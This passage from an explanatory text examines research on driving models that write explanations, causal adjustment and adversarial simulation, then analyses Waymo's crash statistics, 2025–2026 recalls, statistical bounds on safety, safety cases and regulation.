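On difficult scenes, a small version of the model trained without text had a path error of 0.994 metres, measured on the best of six proposed paths. Training on the same clips with explanations reduced the error to 0.868 metres. A version that learned only brief action labels, such as "gentle decelerate", reached 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement came from naming the action without giving a reason for it.

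In closed-loop simulation, the full model left the road 35% less often than the version without text and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. The simulation had only 75 scenarios, so these percentages may be based on just a few events. Because the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, the test also couldn't measure how well the model predicts their reactions.

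### Whether the written reasons steer the car

Better driving after training on explanations doesn't show that the model acts on the reasons it writes. The reward for consistency measures only whether the written reasons and the path agree, and they could agree because the model derives both from the same images. A direct test is to change the written reasons and see whether the path changes.

Chembu and colleagues tried this on one scene, replacing the models' explanations with ones that called for conflicting actions. Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in NVIDIA's series, never changed its planned path. OpenREAD kept the same path whenever it was given the images. A single scene can show that a model is able to ignore its stated reasons, but not how often it does so. *Language2Drive* (2026) uses a similar design on a larger scale to test whether models follow instructions. It keeps the images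 and the car's motion fixed and changes only the command, for example from stopping to going.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, studied counterfactual reasoning by training two versions of each of five small vision-language models on crash videos. Both versions described the scene and chose to stop, slow down or keep going, but before choosing, one also had to reason about how the accident might have been avoided.

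This extra reasoning made the models more cautious. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correctly chose to stop in 46% of the cases where it should have, up from 22%, but it correctly kept going in only 45% of the cases where that was the right choice, down from 59%. On videos without an accident, it chose to brake 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the version that didn't reason about counterfactuals. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the difference.

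Oh and Lee hid parts of each video to test whether the models had learned what causes accidents. People changed their decisions far more often when the hidden object was the cause of the accident than when it was something else. The models changed theirs about as often whatever was hidden. With counterfactual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was, and 52% when only background was.

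The models therefore fail to ignore things that should not influence their decisions. Decisions that change half the time when part of the background is removed are also very unstable, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the true cause. Other results support the same conclusion, however. The models attended to much the same parts of the image with or without counterfactual reasoning. When the researchers added text to accident-free videos, the reasoning version braked more often after harmless text than after a hazard warning (79% against 72%).

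In these experiments, learning to write reasons changed the models' actions, but apparently by making them generally more cautious rather than by helping them find the cause. Oh and Lee note that their findings may not extend to specialised driving systems such as Alpamayo.

A driving model can appear to reason better on a benchmark simply because it steers less. On ordinary driving recordings, a model trained with counterfactual reasoning moved sideways by at least 0.3 metres in 3% of cases, compared with 9% for one trained without it. Most recorded paths are nearly straight, so steering less can lower the average error. But even in scenes where the human driver moved sideways, the model trained with counterfactual reasoning did so only 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the other. Steering too little could cause a crash if an object such as a sofa is lying in the lane.

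### Adjusting for context inside the network

Suppose the cars in a set of recordings brake mostly at intersections. A planner trained on those recordings may slow down at every intersection, even an empty one, and react slowly when a car brakes elsewhere. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat the driving context as a confounder and try to apply the adjustment formula from the hospital example inside the network.

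The formula requires a value of the confounder for each case, which driving datasets don't record. Tang and colleagues create a substitute by running an existing driving model, VAD, on the training data and grouping its internal representations into 19 typical patterns: ten for objects, three for map features and six for moving road users. They then train a new model with added modules that estimate the part of each representation the patterns could predict, and subtract some of it before the planner uses the representation.

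In open-loop tests, the new model had an average path error of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 for a small version of VAD, and a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.44%. On turns, which are much rarer in the data than straight driving, its error was 0.69 metres, compared with 1.07.

Tang and colleagues also gave both models false readings of the car's own speed, to see whether they relied too much on it. With the speed set to zero, the new model's error rose to 4.80 metres and the original's to 6.94. Both errors grew about ninefold, so the new model may depend on the reading nearly as much as the original does. The gap was wider with an absurd reading of 100 metres per second, which produced errors of 6.01 and 18.31 metres. A planner has good reason to use the car's speed, so neither result clearly shows whether the models use it as a shortcut.

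In closed-loop simulation, the new model succeeded on 19% of routes, up from 14%. Another recent model, DriveMoE, succeeded on 49%, so this kind of confounding is evidently not the main problem with these models. The adjustment would also be exact only if the 19 patterns captured every confounder in the data, which isn't guaranteed, and the patterns come from a model that had itself learned the shortcuts. Subtracting context can also remove useful information, since an intersection is sometimes a real reason to slow down.

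### Learning the path for an empty road

A recorded path mixes where the driver wanted to go with how the driver responded to traffic. *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a counterfactual intervention that removes all other road users. It uses the map, the navigation command, the car's speed and the traffic rules to calculate what the car would have done on an empty road.

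One network learns to predict this empty-road path. A second learns to predict, from the surrounding traffic, how the human driver's actual path differs from it. That difference is roughly the effect of other road users plus the driver's personal style. It is small in routine scenes, so the second network can learn mainly from scenes where traffic mattered.

Both networks were necessary. On NAVSIM, a partly simulated driving test, a baseline planner scored 94.7 out of 100 for keeping a safe time to collision. With the first network alone, the score fell to 70.7 because that network does not account for other cars. Adding the second network raised the score to 95.7.

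On a later version of the test, the complete system scored 89.5 overall, two points above its closest competitor. In scenes where the human path differed most from the empty-road path, its lead grew to about ten points (82.3 against 72.4). This is consistent with the method helping in difficult interactions. But Wei and colleagues chose those scenes using the quantity their method is designed to model, which may have favoured it.

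The method changes only the path that the network has to learn, so the images still show all the other cars. The empty-road path is also an assumption about what the driver would have done. A driver who was going slowly because of ice would have gone slowly on an empty road too, but if the map doesn't show the ice, the second network will learn to attribute the slow driving to something else, such as nearby traffic.

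### Generating dangerous traffic

Recordings contain few sudden cut-ins, but a simulator can produce as many as engineers want. The problem is to choose ones that are dangerous and still believable. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which trains a driving policy against an attacker that controls another vehicle. The ideal attacker chooses its path y with probability

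P(y | scene) ∝ P_traffic(y | scene) · exp(−J(y)/τ)

P_traffic is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, as estimated by a model trained on such traffic. J(y) is the driving policy's expected total reward if the other vehicle takes that path. The setting τ determines how strongly the attacker favours paths that give the policy a low reward. If one manoeuvre is 20 times rarer than another but lowers the policy's expected reward by 3τ more, the attacker is equally likely to choose either, since e³ is about 20. The policy's weaknesses change as it improves, so the attacker keeps retraining to find the new ones.

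The researchers trained policies with six learning algorithms and tested them in recorded traffic and in four kinds of adversarial traffic. CAT, in the table, is an older method whose attacker aims only for collisions.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 32.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% |

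ADV-0 training also helped in rare situations that the researchers had found in real recordings and set aside. When the simulated traffic could react to the car, near misses occurred in 63% of these scenes after ADV-0 training, compared with 90% after training on recorded traffic alone. These results are better evidence than success against the attacker, because nobody generated the situations to match the training.

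A policy that crashes in 16% of recorded scenes is still far too unsafe for public roads. The method also hasn't been extended to camera images. Its attacker can make a familiar vehicle behave strangely, but can't produce an object that the simulator doesn't contain. In Go, new attackers kept finding weaknesses even after such training, which is another reason for caution.

### Scores on Waymo's rare scenes

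The robotaxi company Waymo has released a dataset of unusual scenes from its driving logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 0.1% of the driving, and people then rejected about 70% of that, leaving 0.03%. The dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, including scenes of animals or furniture on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking the way.

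In such scenes, several responses may be reasonable, so comparing a plan with the one path in the recording can be unfair. Waymo's raters instead score three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. A plan close to one of these gets that path's rating, and a plan further away gets

rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. If the plan is 20% over the limit, a rating of 10 becomes 6.3. The final score is the average of the scores at three and five seconds ahead, and can't fall below 4.

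The limits are generous. For a car that starts at 40 km/h or more, a plan can be 4 metres too far forward after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five without losing points. If the best path stops just short of a pedestrian, a plan that stops three metres further on gets the same score, although it would hit the pedestrian. The score therefore measures only whether a model chose roughly the right manoeuvre, which may still be unsafe.

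| Model | Uses a language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |
| Poutine | Yes, with written reasoning | 7.986 |
| RAP | No | 8.043 |
| DriveMA-4B | Yes, with short action labels | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 with adjusted guidance | Yes, with written reasoning | 8.135 |

Swin-Trajectory and Poutine date from Waymo's 2025 challenge. *DriveMA* (2026) gives the scores for RAP and DriveMA. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports the highest published score as of October 2026. Its method leaves Alpamayo-1.5 unchanged and adjusts the guidance of the model's path at each decoding step. The result is impressive because NVIDIA trained the model for a different vehicle with different cameras.

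The best model with a language backbone leads RAP by only 0.09 points here. That lead should be much larger if general knowledge and written reasoning were essential in rare scenes. On the scenes that Waymo selected by hand as especially challenging, a smaller version of DriveMA scored 7.251 and RAP scored 7.204. *DriveMA* reports that its short action labels led to better plans than longer reasoning did in earlier models, which fits the finding that much of Alpamayo-R1's improvement came from naming the action. Alpamayo-1.5, the model behind the top score, answered only 37% of CausalDriveBench's questions correctly.

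## Deploying narrow systems where rare cases are dangerous

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers in more than ten American cities without a human driver, and they crash far less often than human drivers do. But in 2026, one drove into a flood, and others repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. A crash rate averages over millions of ordinary miles, so it can be low even if a system handles some rare situations badly.

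### A much lower crash rate than human drivers

Robotaxi companies have had to report much smaller bumps than human drivers do, so raw crash counts aren't comparable. To deal with this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors, and answered yes or maybe for 22%.

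Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, which makes Waymo's 68% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

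Waymo's own comparison with average human drivers covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and shows 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo had about three crashes in the serious category, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Such a large gap is very unlikely to be luck. If Waymo's true average over that distance were eight serious crashes, it would have three or fewer only about 4% of the time, and eight would still be 86% fewer than 58.

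Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and its method has passed peer review. It also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which IIHS did not do. This adjustment may be one reason Waymo's figures for San Francisco look so much better than IIHS's, although the two also count different kinds of crash.

Waymo states in a post on its website that at least 841 people avoided injuries. This is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if humans had driven the same miles. It depends on those miles being as dangerous as the average human miles in the comparison, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day. Operating limits can also bias the comparison. If a company suspends its service in heavy storms while people keep driving, its cars avoid some of the most dangerous miles, and its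 crash rate looks better than its driving alone would justify.

Both comparisons also leave out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The evidence for Waymo's good safety record therefore doesn't cover the freeway problems behind two of its 2026 recalls. The Inquirer also reports that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure.

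Such problems would barely show up in crash statistics if they rarely led to a crash. If a fault caused one extra crash every 50 million miles, it would account for about one of the 64 crashes in the IIHS data, but the margin of error on a count of 64 is about 16 in either direction.

People disagree about how far a good average safety record should excuse individual failures. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that consistent data from millions of miles should count for more than a viral video or an isolated incident. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier gives the objection that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. The total number of crashes also matters, and it can rise while the rate falls. Crashes involving Waymo cars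 in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it. This counts as a recall even if the fix is an over-the-air software update. Waymo filed at least five such reports in twelve months.

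| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars stopped for a school bus, then set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, cars could slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Limits based on weather and maps, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed | Software update, better handling of planned closures, more remote help |
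| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | No freeway trips until a remedy is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could fail to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand | Software update |

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, then continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away.

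Waymo describes the construction-zone incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped freeway trips, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

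The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars entered an active construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. These two incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to bar Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips elsewhere too.

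The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to the filing described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled a car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

In July 2026, Amazon's Zoox recalled more than a hundred robotaxis that could fail to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

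### What might have gone wrong inside the system

The field for the cause is blank in the filing, so it is unclear why the flooded car didn't stop. The car had detected the water, but its software may not have accounted for what deep water does to cars. It may instead have underestimated the depth, or treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger because another car could hit it from behind. Engineers could distinguish between these explanations in a simulator by giving the system the correct depth and seeing whether the car stops, then removing the traffic behind it and trying again.

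Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise a zone is a perception error, which a car could make even if its software correctly modelled why construction zones are dangerous. Prioritising the wrong hazard is closer to a causal error, because it involves comparing what would happen under different actions, but it could also result from a badly chosen setting.

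The hand-signal crash resembles Nayebi's case of the parked van, because the car needed to remember something it could no longer see. Even if the intersection is clear, the car should not enter it when an officer has just told it to wait. A broad understanding of police officers would be one solution, but a narrow rule that keeps the car stopped after a stop signal until there is a signal to go might also work.

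### Tighter limits and software updates

Waymo first responded to the flood problem by tightening its cars' operating limits, the conditions in which it allows them to drive. It did so for the whole fleet on the day of the incident, without having to find out why the car had kept going. The new limits keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher flood risk. Safety then depends partly on weather forecasts and maps, which can also be wrong. For example, a car may already be on the road when an unexpected cloudburst begins.

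Software updates let a service keep running, but they have to work in situations that differ from the ones that prompted them. Two of Waymo's updates apparently did not work well enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite corrective actions after similar incidents in May.

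The school-bus problem also seems to have continued after the fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described the defect as already remedied on every affected car. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. Most of the violations occurred after the date Waymo gave for deploying the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained the Go program on one kind of ring, and opponents found others.

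One part of the June update made cars slow down when they detected that they *might* be in a construction zone, so it relied less on recognising every zone correctly. Slowing down reduces the harm from a mistake, but it delays the car unnecessarily when there is no construction zone.

### When stopping is the problem

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion, and eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the company had to take them off the road.

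After the outage, Waymo said that its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and had crossed thousands of dead signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the outage produced so many requests at once that some cars had to wait.

Calling a person is a good fallback when cars run into trouble one at a time, but a power cut affects all of them at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request for help per hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds to answer. About eight workers can keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, the fleet needs about 83. A fallback that passed every test with a single car could still fail, so the company has to plan for the busiest hour.

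A fault in the system itself can have the same effect. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road.

### The 3/N rule

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

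(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on nearly 100 deaths.

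Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes in their study period, but applying the 3/N rule to about 50 million driverless miles gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than five times the human death rate. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver.

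Waymo's fleet has grown much faster than that calculation assumed. It has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required, but their figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's data include about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, regardless of fault, and the upper bound on the fatality rate depends on how many of these were fatal.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
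|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the bound would only just match the human rate. The comparison is also rough, because the human figure counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways. Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles before anyone could judge its fatality rate. That seems about right, because average drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, so a fleet that caused four would almost certainly be safer. At its average pace between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Waymo would reach a billion miles in about five more years, and sooner if it keeps growing.

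The large fall in serious injuries is good evidence that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, since many of the same crashes cause both. It is weaker evidence about unusual hazards like deep water, which might injure people rarely but fatally.

The calculation also treats every mile as a repeat of the same trial. But Waymo keeps changing its software and moving into new cities, so some miles come from a different system in different conditions. The trials aren't fully independent either, because all the cars run similar software. When seven of them enter the same kind of construction zone in one day, a single fault may be the cause each time.

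### Testing rare scenes on purpose

Testers don't have to wait for rare scenes to occur by chance. They can divide the problem into two parts:

failures per mile = Σ_s (scenes of type s per mile) × P(failure | scene of type s)

Suppose a car encounters a flooded lane once in a million miles, and the company wants fewer than one flood-related failure per 100 million miles. The car then has to fail in fewer than 1% of flooded lanes. By the 3/N rule, it must drive through 300 flooded lanes without a failure to show this. Finding that many on the road would take about 300 million miles, but a simulator could produce them in an afternoon.

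Testers can also concentrate on the worst versions of a scene, as long as they correct for it afterwards. If deep water makes up 1% of real flooded lanes but 50% of the simulated ones, each simulated failure in deep water should count as 0.02 of a failure. In general, with n simulated scenes x₁ to xₙ,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ_i F(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

F is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't, p is how often the scene occurs in reality, and q is how often the simulator produces it. Lancelin and colleagues applied the same correction to their copied heatwave simulations.

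The saving depends on the assumptions:

- **The real frequencies are right.** If flooded lanes are five times as common as the company believes, the failure rate from flooding is five times its estimate, however many scenes it simulates.
- **The simulator is right about what happens next.** It has to predict how a car behaves in moving water, or how the driver behind reacts when it brakes.
- **The simulator covers every important type of scene.** If it never produces an officer who disappears behind a truck, q is zero for that scene, and the estimate leaves it out without any warning.

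The first two are causal and statistical claims that engineers can check against real data. The third is much harder to check, but statistics can help. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance of the next observation being a new type is roughly the share of past observations whose type has appeared only once. If 40 of a company's 200 incident reports are one of a kind, the next incident has about a 20% chance of being a new type. This estimate depends on someone's judgement about which incidents belong to the same type, and on conditions staying the same.

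An attacker trained to cause crashes, like the one in ADV-0, can find scenes that nobody thought to list. But finding a failure doesn't show how often it would happen on the road, so the calculation above is still needed.

### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether to release a system, and its crash statistics to check that decision afterwards. The statistics come too late to justify the first driverless trip in a new city.

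A company might argue that three safeguards protect passengers from flooding. The service avoids roads that are likely to flood, its cars recognise deep water if they meet it anyway, and they then stop safely. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as comparisons of forecasts with past floods, detection tests in rain and darkness, and braking tests with traffic behind the car.

Suppose forecasts miss 10% of floods, the car fails to recognise 5% of deep water, and it fails to stop safely 2% of the time when it does recognise it. If these failures are independent, the safeguards all fail in about 0.7% of floods:

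0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.007

But a sudden cloudburst could both make the forecast wrong and block the cameras' view. If the car misses half of the deep water in such storms, both safeguards fail in about 5% of floods, seven times as many. The storm is a confounder because it causes both failures, so a safety case needs a causal model of the hazards even if the driving software doesn't contain one.

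The safety case also has to cover what happens after a safeguard works. A car that stops for water on a fast road has to warn the traffic behind it, and someone has to fetch the passengers. Finally, the company has to say which observations would show the argument is wrong. A company that claims its cars recognise 99% of construction zones should review that claim immediately if several cars enter one in a single day.

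### Standards and laws

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in a vehicle is broken, for example because its software can't handle an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low, although the standard gives them no way to determine how many unknown ones are left.

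UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main technical author, covers the safety case. It lists topics and common mistakes that a safety case must address, and calls for independent assessment and for monitoring after release. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. A company could follow it and still make a wrong assumption, but an outside assessor would have a better chance of noticing.

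In the US, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards. Federal law doesn't require NHTSA to approve a driving system before it goes on the road, but NHTSA can investigate and demand recalls afterwards. In a letter about the flood recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to describe its final remedy. States can add their own rules. California's ban, for instance, lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, which IIHS argues makes it impossible to monitor the safety of a rapidly growing industry.

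Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in the environment where they operate. It suggests backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do this. Developers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, like the one at the cancer centre, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

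Article 15 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Under the postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025, the latest start dates are December 2027 and August 2028. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which fall under EU vehicle law, but future rules under that law must take its requirements into account.

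The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI systems for a stated use and group of patients before they go on sale. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can also get advance approval for specified changes to a model. The manufacturer must describe the changes, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. An updated model is partly a new system, a problem that also affects robotaxis. Advance approval addresses this problem, but the manufacturer can specify only changes it has thought of, and the tests may include few patients with rare conditions.

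### Whether narrow systems are safer

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI can do most of what people want through separate services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources. He was mainly concerned with the risk of general agents that pursue their own goals, but bounding a system's task also helps with rare hazards because it limits what the system can encounter. Waymo, for example, could take its whole fleet off freeways with a single decision, while the developer of a general-purpose assistant can't limit what users might ask as clearly.

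Richens and Everitt's theorem supports this argument, because a system that faces fewer shifts may need less causal knowledge. Operating limits that rule out snow therefore also reduce the causal knowledge a car needs, provided they actually keep it out of the snow.

The opposing argument is that a narrow system lacks the wider knowledge people use when something odd happens. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting a rolling police roadblock for the first time. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down because an officer swerving across the road with lights on probably wanted traffic to slow. He worked this out from what he knew about the police, not from a traffic rule. Hogan argues that driving is a social activity, and that software will have to learn to handle a million such situations one at a time.

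His example shows how useful general knowledge can be, but giving a car that knowledge may not be enough. On Waymo's rare scenes, the best planner built on a language model did only slightly better than one without a language model, and driving models can produce actions that don't follow from the reasons they write. A model may be able to explain what a roadblock is and still try to overtake it. Testers would also need to check more abilities in a general model, including many that a car doesn't need.

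Another possibility is to keep the driving system narrow and get the wider knowledge from people. Remote assistance does roughly this, and it has the weakness that the San Francisco outage exposed. It also works only if the car can wait for an answer and detects that it needs help, which the car that lost sight of the officer apparently failed to do.

Narrow systems are easiest to justify when someone can check in advance whether a case falls within the system's limits, and the system can stop safely if it goes outside them. A hospital can restrict an X-ray program to adults and one type of scanner, and send everything else to a radiologist. Waymo can similarly use maps to restrict freeway driving and, to some extent, weather forecasts to avoid floods. Such limits are less useful against hazards that can appear anywhere within them. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the police divert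 it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. Staying put and obeying would both violate its limits, so it would need some way to judge which is safer.
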